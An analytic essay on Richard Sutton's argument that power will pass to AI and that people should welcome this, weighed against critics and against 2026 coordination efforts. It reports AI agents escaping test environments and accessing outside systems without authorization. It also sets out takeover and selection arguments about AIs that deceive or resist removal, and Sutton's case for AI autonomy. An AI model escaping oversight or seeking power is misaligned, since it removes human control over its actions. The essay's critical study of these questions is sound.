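# Richard Sutton's case for welcoming AI succession and rejecting AI doom

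## Sutton's research and his view of intelligence

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions get more reward. He holds the minority view that power and resources will pass from present-day humans to AIs, or to humans who augment themselves with AI, a change he calls succession. He thinks people should welcome succession, and that it is a mistake to fear AI or control it centrally. Many researchers in alignment, the work of making an AI's goals and behavior fit what people intend or value, dispute much of this. His position is based on his account of what intelligence is and how machines will come to have it.

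Sutton earned a psychology degree at Stanford in 1978 and a computer science doctorate at the University of Massachusetts in 1984, and he joined the University of Alberta in 2003, according to the biography for his Stanford talk (Sutton, 2023). In 2017 he, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski founded an Edmonton office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). Google's parent company closed the office in 2023, and Sutton went on to work at Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's start-up. In March 2025 he and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on reinforcement learning. In July 2026 he left Keen to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that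 he wrote on leaving that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need new ideas.

### Learning from reward

Sutton uses the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a system without goals merely behaves (full transcript in Patel's *Richard Sutton*). Reinforcement learning expresses a goal as a numerical reward. An agent, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals, receives a stream of observations and rewards and tries to maximize its total reward over time. The mathematics doesn't specify what the reward stands for. In chess it is winning, and Sutton suggested that for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts.

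Reward often comes late. A chess player gets none until the game ends, and must still find out which of forty moves helped. Temporal-difference learning, the technique most closely tied to Sutton's name, deals with this by having the agent learn a value function V, which estimates the total reward still to come from any situation s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

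Here s′ is the next situation and r is the reward received in moving to it. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the step size α sets how much each experience changes the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, so that V is roughly the chance of winning. The agent rates a position at 0.5. It captures a piece, the opponent replies, and the agent rates the new position at 0.7. The game is still going, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the estimate for the earlier position rises by a tenth of that, to 0.52. The positive error also makes the agent more likely to make that capture again. On the last move of a won game, r is 1 and there is no next position to value, so a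 position rated 0.9 goes up to 0.91. Over many games, these updates carry the actual results back, one move at a time, to the estimates for early positions.

A reinforcement learning agent isn't told which move was correct, whereas a supervised learning system adjusts itself to match examples of right answers. Sutton's disagreement with the rest of the field is largely about this difference. Programs that learn from their own play have a strong record. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning to reach the top level in backgammon in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later used it in chess.

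### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from cases like these that, across AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that the cost of computation falls exponentially. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by building in what people know about the task. This works for the length of a typical project, but over a slightly longer period, a program that can turn extra computation into better performance overtakes theirs. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale with computation without limit.

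He gives four cases. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with a value function learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, starting with a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. The essay closes by arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should stop building them in and supply only the methods for finding them: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can".

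The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that these systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the front end of an image-recognition network so that it can recognise an object anywhere in the picture. They also choose the architecture and the training regime, and put knowledge into the labels on millions of training images. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to count only the ingenuity that a method saves and ignore what it requires elsewhere. He also wanted to count energy use. A self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

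Sutton partly concedes the point about design in his essay, where he acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, the feature Brooks had in mind. They disagree about how much structure people should supply, and the essay offers no way to measure that. Sutton has moved closer to Brooks's position on energy, since Oak Lab's stated aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Language models have since given some support to both views. They improved as developers used more computation, as Sutton's rule would predict, but they learned from human writing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

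Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once millions of AI researchers could handcraft solutions. Sutton dismissed the question, saying that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and that what held for seventy years need not hold for the next seventy. That is a sensible way to treat a generalisation from four cases, but it also limits how far Sutton can rely on the lesson. In the same interview he used it to predict that systems which learn from experience will supersede language models, and he admitted that he was speculating about why starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly.

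### The Alberta Plan and OaK

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a five-to-ten-year alternative to the approach the essay warns against. The agent it describes starts simple and becomes complex only through long interaction with a complex world. It learns from ordinary experience, without special training sets or human help. It has no separate training phase and keeps learning while in use. Sutton regards what the field now calls continual learning as simply learning.

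The agent has four parts, and it can learn all of them:

- Perception condenses past observations into a state, the agent's sense of where it is now.
- The policy picks an action for that state. An agent may have several policies.
- The value function estimates how well things are going, by the rule above or a relative of it.
- The transition model predicts what would follow from an action. The agent plans by imagining outcomes with this model and letting the value function judge them.

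Patel wondered whether a single reward number could carry enough information to teach an agent everything a new employee learns on the job. Sutton answered that the agent learns a transition model from every sensation, and that only a small part of this model depends on reward.

The plan's twelve steps begin with representation. In step 1, the system tunes a separate step size for each of its weights, instead of using one α set by hand. In step 2, it invents new features and drops useless ones. Steps 3 to 6 extend this to prediction and control, including tasks that never end. Step 7 adds planning, step 8 is a first complete prototype that can model only one time step ahead, and step 9 adds a way to choose what to plan about. Step 10 lets the agent plan over longer stretches of time, and step 11 is an architecture called Oak, now usually written OaK, for "options and knowledge". In step 12,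 such an agent amplifies the intelligence of another agent, human or artificial.

An option is a way of behaving plus a condition for stopping. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's abstract of a 2025 talk, lists five stages in which an OaK agent creates its own options. Sutton illustrates them with a video of a baby among toys. The baby notices that a toy makes a sound (a feature) and sets itself the problem of getting the sound again (a subtask). It learns movements that do this (an option) and what tends to happen when it makes them (a model). It can then use that knowledge to decide what to do next (planning). OaK keeps scoring all these elements for usefulness and replaces the ones that never help.

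OaK is still mostly a design. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado, Holland and colleagues (2022) tested the stages from subtask to planning in small grid worlds of two and four rooms, but they ran the stages one after another, whereas OaK needs them all to run at once. The main obstacle is continual learning. A neural network that trains on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, and over time it can lose the ability to learn at all. Sutton's group has a partial remedy, continual backpropagation, which periodically resets little-used units to small random weights. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said of reliable continual learning that "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he could not show a large-scale example of OaK (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May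 13*, 2026).

The Alberta Plan contains twelve technical steps and no proposal about who should hold power. A post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about a speech Sutton gave in Shanghai in 2023, wrongly presents it as a plan for transferring power to AI. The closest statement is in the introduction, where Sutton and his co-authors grant that any powerful technology can be abused but say they are convinced that more far-sighted intelligence will be good for the world overall. Sutton's claim that succession is coming is from his talks and interviews, not the plan.

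### The dispute over language models

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict human text and often train further by reinforcement learning. Patel argued for building on such models, and Sutton rejected nearly every step of his argument. In Sutton's view, a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that the model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say, and that without a right answer it cannot have "prior knowledge". Patel replied that predicting the next word is a goal. Sutton disagreed, because the prediction changes nothing in the world and because a surprising reply from a user doesn't change the weights of a model already in use.

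Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought that much human skill begins in imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to reason out alone. Sutton accepted the example but called imitation a small layer on top of trial and error. He argued that infants wave their arms without anyone showing them which muscles to move, and that squirrels do not go to school. He said that "if we understood a squirrel", we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

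Patel's best point was that imitation gives a model sensible first attempts, which reinforcement learning then improves, as with the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because the system can have the goal of finding a proof. This is a large concession, since a reward for a correct proof supplies the standard of right and wrong that he says language models lack. His objection to models without goals therefore cannot cover a model trained this way. His two remaining claims are that human text is a bad place to start and that a system that stops learning when people begin to use it will always fall short. He bases the second claim on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that no training set can anticipate the part of it where the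 agent will work. Javed objects less than Sutton to starting with human text. He told Sequoia Capital that developers may pre-train as much as they like, and that the big disagreement is over letting the model learn afterwards.

Sutton returned to the subject in June 2026 in a recorded speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. It opens with an old joke about a referee who finds a paper both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton applies this to generative AI, by which he means systems that learn from examples to produce more of the same kind. Their output is good where it follows the examples and novel where it is random. He argues that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work and keeping the best. In his view, a model trained by supervised learning cannot discover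 anything because it cannot evaluate its own output as it runs.

Sutton allows exceptions, including AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, the mathematics system AlphaProof and Claude Code, and says that some language models have additions that take them beyond supervised learning. Two of these examples fit his thesis poorly, because Claude Code is a programming agent built on a language model and AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures, which is supervised learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* rightly stresses that his target is "ordinary" generative AI, without search, output checking or reinforcement learning.

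In May 2025, the year before the speech, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Work like this is both novel and good, so if Sutton is read as saying that language models can have no part in discovery, that claim is wrong.

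These systems don't refute the narrower claim, about supervised learning alone, because AlphaEvolve's evaluator supplies the step that Sutton finds missing, and leading language models also go through reinforcement learning. But the claim holds partly because of how Sutton defines ordinary generative AI. If a pure text predictor is combined with a proof checker and only the attempts that pass are kept, the combination has all three of his ingredients, but he no longer counts it as ordinary generative AI. It is also not obvious that imitation leaves a model unable to judge its own work. Human writing is full of people checking their reasoning and starting again, and Patel had pointed out that models do this too.

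AlphaEvolve is stronger evidence against the view that human text is the wrong starting point, at least in mathematics, since its proposals came from models first trained on such text. It is weaker evidence about learning during use, or about tasks where nobody can write down the rules. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that in games and mathematics the program already has a model of what each move does, and that he knew of no system that had learned a model of its world and then planned with it. He suspected there was a counterexample, and DeepMind's MuZero is one. It learned its own model of Atari and board games and searched with it. It is safer to say, as Javed does, that no system yet does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself.

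Sutton's tone on language models has softened a little. In the same interview he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and put them at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

### Forecasts

Sutton talks about superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental work, but he is cautious about when human-like intelligence will arrive. In March 2025, he gave a one-in-four chance that someone would create it by 2030 and even odds by 2040, in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. Two Chinese reports recorded his views on timing when he was in Shanghai for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on July 19, 2026. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports him saying that OaK could not be built yet and that general intelligence might take five, ten or even twenty years. In the interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he gave 2040 as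 the median estimate, possibly ten years too late or twenty too early. He attributed that estimate to the industry, so it is weaker evidence of his own view than the 2025 odds, though both give the same year.

Sutton was more definite about his own line of research, telling 金 that within eight years learning from experience would have as much standing in the field as language models have today. The previous eight years had disappointed him because the industry had focused on human data, even though AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already shown what a program could learn from its own play.

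## The argument that succession is inevitable

Near the end of the September 2025 interview, Sutton offered "a four-part argument" that succession is inevitable. In Patel's transcript the steps run as follows:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
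3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is "sort of inevitable". Patel accepted all four points and the conclusion. Sutton made the same four points that month in a keynote in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

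The conclusion is about who holds power. It does not by itself imply human extinction, because people could live on, perhaps well, with less power. Sutton added that the outcomes could be good or bad. He did not say when succession would happen, though he has elsewhere estimated a 50% chance of human-like intelligence by 2040.

The conclusion also covers two quite different futures, one in which AIs hold power themselves and one in which power belongs to humans who have augmented their abilities with AI. If using an AI assistant counts as augmentation, the second has partly arrived, and few would be surprised if people with better tools gained power over people without them. The disputed claim is that AIs themselves will end up in charge.

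### Whether people can agree on limits

The first step is that people disagree about how the world should be run. Sutton needs it because people who could act together might decide to stop AI development at human level, or to keep AIs out of power. The step is plainly true today, but people who disagree about how to run the world can still agree on one narrow matter. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under mutual inspection. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

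The treaty's success weakens Sutton's argument, but its end supports the argument just as much, because he sets no time limit and a single failure at any date is enough. An agreement with a constant 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. The yearly risk need not stay constant, though, and even if succession is inevitable in the long run, a delay of several decades could change what kind of AI people build and under what rules.

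Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to the interview that people need not accept AI dominance as their only option, or that humans will always be unable to coordinate. His reply challenges Sutton's premise but does not show how coordination would work, and he does not think it would be easy. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handing the future to AI but acknowledges "very strong forces pushing towards a handover", and thinks that once superintelligence exists, the known alternatives to a handover look even worse. He concludes that without a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. He comes close to granting Sutton's fourth step, but wants people to coordinate before the third.

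Several attempts in 2026 give some evidence about whether coordination is possible. In the first, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,171 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

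The signers' diagnosis is close to Sutton's first step. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow down together. They regard this as a problem to solve, whereas Sutton takes it as given. One signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter for helping to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did has to know that they are thinking along the same lines.

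Anthropic has suggested coordinating through a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on intermediate-range missile agreements, Scientific American reported. The leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

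The one text that rival companies have jointly signed is much more modest. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, and its oversight does not limit how capable AI may become or how fast. Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

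Amodei wants legislation to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, proposes a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process of AIs building ever better AIs
- measures to pace the most advanced AI development generally

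He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He agrees with Sutton to that extent, but argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

Anthropic has begun to slow its own development unilaterally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On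 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal law should set minimum requirements that states can add to, but judged Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He objected that the company is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example for others.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, which would allow for Sutton's augmented humans. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people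 AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the first step in Sutton's argument is that society has no single view on such things.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that rises as safeguards improve can still constrain a company, but only if somebody enforces it, and so far nobody does. However, according to Constantin, OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its isolated training environment.

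By early December 2026, these efforts had produced no common limit on the capability or speed of AI, and their international cooperation had gone no further than steps towards an incident hotline between the United States and China. That is roughly what Sutton would expect. But two fierce competitors had each held back work at some loss to themselves, and their leaders were asking for rules that would bind their own companies. Competition makes restraint more difficult but evidently not impossible. The pauses were short, though, and neither company has had to give up a lasting lead, which would be a much harder test.

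### Understanding intelligence and passing human level

Sutton's second step, that researchers will come to understand intelligence, may be more than his argument needs. Succession requires only that someone build superintelligence, whether or not anyone understands it. Developers have already built large language models without being able to explain fully how they work, though by Sutton's own standard the project is unfinished because reliable continual learning is still missing. If people build superintelligence without understanding it, they will also know less about its goals, which makes the fourth step more worrying.

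Progress up to December 2026 strongly supports the third step. Human level was not a natural stopping point in Go, where AlphaGo was already superhuman and AlphaZero was better still, as Patel reminded Sutton. The same now seems true of much more general work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write a coherent line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports.

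None of this establishes that people *will not* stop. That prediction about their choices rests on the first step. The builders' current intentions do support Sutton's prediction. Even while proposing limits, OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Gaining power and being in charge

Sutton gave Patel no separate argument for the fourth step, but his definition of intelligence suggests one. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, then a more intelligent agent will usually have a reason to acquire them and the skill to do it. Humans' dominance over other animals fits this pattern.

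All this supports a tendency, but it does not show that the most intelligent agent must end up in charge. The cleverest people don't generally rule, because law, inheritance, alliances and sheer numbers also count. Sutton told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls nation states or atom bombs. A defender of the fourth step can answer that people differ little in intelligence, whereas superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. With a gap that wide, human institutions might offer little protection against an AI that tried to take control.

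Whether an AI would want control depends on its goals. Reinforcement learning doesn't specify what the reward stands for, so nothing in Sutton's theory requires an AI to keep the resources it acquires or to put its own judgment above people's. A lawyer can use great skill and a client's money while the client makes the decisions. If designers could build AIs that reliably worked this way and let people correct them or switch them off, AIs might manage most of the world's resources without being in charge.

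Patel similarly suggested that developers could teach AIs to be honest and to refuse to do harm without first settling what true morality is, as parents do with their children. Sutton did not object to teaching general principles, but he expected the children to "still come up with different values". This is a serious difficulty for an AI that keeps learning throughout its use, as Sutton's would, because its designers would need the goals they chose to remain intact through years of further change.

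Designers cannot yet reliably control even present AI systems. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. These cases show that choosing an AI's goals doesn't guarantee the intended behavior, though they don't show that the models were seeking power.

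Even a perfect method would not be enough if only some developers used it, because one laboratory's deferential AI does not stop another laboratory from building an ambitious one. The fourth step therefore depends on the first. Designers could break the link between intelligence and power in any one system, but to break it in every system, they would all have to agree to do so or be forced to.

### Critics who share much of the reasoning

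Two of the best-known warnings about losing control to AI start from this same lack of coordination. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection needs only three conditions, and that AIs will meet them. First, AIs must vary, and they will because developers will make many different ones. Second, traits must carry over from one generation to the next, as they do when developers copy or adapt a successful system. Third, some variants must spread more than others.

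Competition between companies and between armed forces then determines which AIs spread. A company that lets its AI act with less supervision may move faster than a cautious rival, so the rival has to follow or lose business. Over many rounds, even if nobody intends it, the AIs that spread will tend to be those that take over human roles, gain influence and make themselves hard to remove, and some will deceive people when doing so gives them an advantage. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning they promote their own spread at the expense of others.

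The comparison with nature is the argument's weak point. People choose which AIs to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, and customers have good reason to prefer obedient ones. But buyers can select only for what they can observe, and a system that appears obedient while cutting corners may outsell one that really is obedient. How far selection will favor selfish AIs therefore depends on how well people can inspect AIs and on whether anyone punishes companies that sell selfish ones. Hendrycks proposes interventions of this sort, in which developers carefully design AIs' motivations and constrain what they can do, and institutions reward cooperation over racing.

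*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without any AI seeking it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people leverage even where their formal rights are weak. As AI replaces human labor and thought, institutions will need people less, and people will lose that leverage. Votes and consumer choices may also count for less as AIs make more decisions and produce more of the culture that shapes what people want.

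Losses of human influence in one area can speed up losses in another. A business that earns most of its income from AI can use the money to lobby for laws that favor further automation, and the new laws then increase its income. The process could continue even if every AI obeyed its owner, because each owner would have good reasons to replace people. This limits how much designers could achieve by getting each AI's goals right. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe even without a violent takeover.

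Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. People keep some leverage if their work remains necessary or if they own a large enough share of the AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence, and governments to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's control over institutions. All of this is easier to do early, while institutions still depend on human cooperation.

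Hendrycks and Kulveit's group both accept much of what Sutton says about where competition leads, but they argue for intervening because of what will probably happen if nobody does. Sutton infers from the same competition that succession is inevitable, which follows only if intervention is bound to fail.

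## The argument that succession should be welcomed

Succession could be inevitable and still be bad, so Sutton needs separate reasons for welcoming it. At a Toronto conference in 2023, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AIs autonomy one day, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* That July he went further in his talk "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He told the audience not to fear or resist succession: "We should embrace it and prepare for it." He also asked why anyone would want more intelligent beings "kept subservient to us".

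Two papers on AI risk soon quoted the talk as a warning. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) calls Sutton an egregious example of a "collaborationist". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists him among people whose beliefs might lead someone to unleash AIs or let them displace humanity. Both papers attribute to him a line about AIs displacing us "from existence", and the first also quotes him as saying that it "behooves us" to bow out when we can no longer contribute. These words closely match a passage in roboticist Hans Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, so Sutton was probably quoting it. The quotation still suggests some sympathy with Moravec, but it is weak evidence that Sutton himself accepts human extinction.

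Hendrycks and colleagues also report that Sutton asked "why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" They cite a tweet from September 2022, but the text in their reference list doesn't include the question, only his prediction of an intellectual achievement "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". The question can be answered in Sutton's own terms. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a very intelligent agent with bad goals does more harm than a stupid one. People who choose a judge or a president look for honesty and a willingness to leave office as well as intelligence.

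By 2025 Sutton was putting succession in a much larger context. He called his first big public talk after the Turing Award *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, according to Amii, the Alberta institute that hosted it. In the September interview with Patel, he explained what he meant by the age of design and gave most of his reasons for welcoming it.

### From replication to design

Sutton began by noting that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better. He told Patel that finding out what intelligence is would be "a great success for science, humanities". Few would disagree, but welcoming that knowledge doesn't settle who should hold power afterwards, just as discovering nuclear fission didn't settle whether anyone should build a bomb.

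He then asked Patel to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". Dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Sutton counts these as the four great stages of the universe. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents produce intelligent children without knowing what makes them intelligent. Designers who understood intelligence could change it on purpose and much faster. Their AIs would design further AIs, until design had replaced replication.

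Sutton's own research blurs this contrast, because he wants agents to develop their own beliefs and habits from experience. People would design such an agent's learning rule, but they might understand what it came to believe and do no better than parents understand a teenager. Earlier in the interview, Sutton had described how an AI's mind could be corrupted. It might send out copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorb what they had learned, along with viruses or hidden goals. "It could be your destruction," he said, and he expected this to become a big concern.

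Even if the four stages are accurate, their order doesn't show that the latest is an improvement. In several billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably destroy the Earth, and nobody would call this good because it comes later. The argument needs a further premise about what makes a stage valuable. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI scientist whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote, finds grandeur in the universe's progress from lower to higher complexity. But on one standard mathematical definition, a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which makes random noise about as complex as anything can be. Intelligence is a better candidate, but on Sutton's definition it can serve cruel goals as well as kind ones.

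The point of view of the universe does not favor AIs either. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used that phrase for the principle that any one individual's good matters as much as any other's. On that principle, AIs might count for a great deal if things can go well or badly for them, but eight billion people would still count in full.

Sutton may intend the four stages more to change how people feel than to prove his conclusion. In the abstract for *The future of AI*, a 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he writes that AI "can be viewed as" the inevitable next big step of the universe, and that people should then embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is a sensible response to anything inevitable, including a fatal illness, but pride makes sense only if the thing is good, and its inevitability does not show that it is.

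### Whether AIs are our offspring

Sutton told Patel that people can choose to call AIs offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say "they're not us" and be horrified. He was puzzled that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

The idea goes back at least to Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, from the 1990s, he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view". He also thought robots would be more likely than our biological children to resurrect us, according to a 1995 Wired article in Elon University's collection of predictions.

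The economist Robin Hanson gives a fuller argument in *AIs will be our mind children* (Quillette, 2023). He compares AIs to descendants who might one day settle in space. If people on Earth and people in space became rivals, each side might have reason to favor its own. But Hanson thinks that before any space people exist, evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant rather than another. He sees AIs the same way, as descendants who will spread through the space of possible minds instead of physical space.

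The comparison leaves out a difference many people care about. Space settlers would be the biological children of human parents, whereas AIs could spread while human families died out. Hanson can answer that loyalty to genes is misplaced, and adoptive parents would agree. But people alive now also have their own interests, which an AI could harm whether or not it counted as a descendant.

Patel accepted the kinship for the sake of argument but denied that it was enough. He said that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we thought they would be Nazis. He added that AIs could gain great power quickly, before people fully understood them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens, and that attitudes to change depend on how good one thinks the present is. Neither point resolves Patel's objection. A parent can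 love a violent son and still refuse to give him a gun. Kinship may be a reason to treat AIs well, but calling them our children does not make them behave better.

### Humanity's record and its claim on the future

Sutton thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad". He told Patel that humanity may be the best thing there has been but that its record is not very good, so he is open to change. Patel objected that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian with every reason to be tired of the tsar should still have asked what would replace him. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, then turned to the limits of their control over it.

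Sutton's low opinion of the present makes succession easier to justify, but he still has to show that the odds of a good outcome are high enough, and he offered Patel no estimate of them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone rates the present world at 4 out of 10 and thinks succession will lead to either a 9 or a 0. On average, succession beats the present only if the good outcome has a probability above 4/9, or about 44 percent. Someone who rates the present at 7 would need about 78 percent. These averages also ignore that some mistakes are permanent. The Soviet state collapsed after about seventy years, but people might never be able to remove a superintelligence that governed badly.

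Sutton's last reason is that humanity has no special claim on the future. He warned against "the feeling of entitlement", the idea that we were here first and so things should always go well for us. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have. People have much more control over their own lives and families, and he thought it appropriate to work on goals at that local level. He found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, and likely to cause conflict, since other people want different futures.

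Sutton has a point about grand plans for the universe. But most people who oppose succession only want themselves and their children to keep their say in how they live, which isn't a claim to control everyone's future. Protecting one's family is also the kind of local goal that Sutton recommends. And if entitlement is a fault, the people who build superintelligence are at least as open to the charge, because they are shaping the future for everyone else.

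Patel's comparison with raising children offers a middle course. Parents should not plan for a son to become president and a daughter to run Intel, he said, but they can give both good values in case they do gain power. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on which values to teach, but he did not reject the idea. If some principles are worth teaching to AIs, then most of what Patel was asking for follows, because some successors are better than others and people may reasonably try to influence which kind they get.

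### Whether the outcome is certain to be good

Sutton accepts two limits on his case. He told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and he agreed that change should be voluntary.

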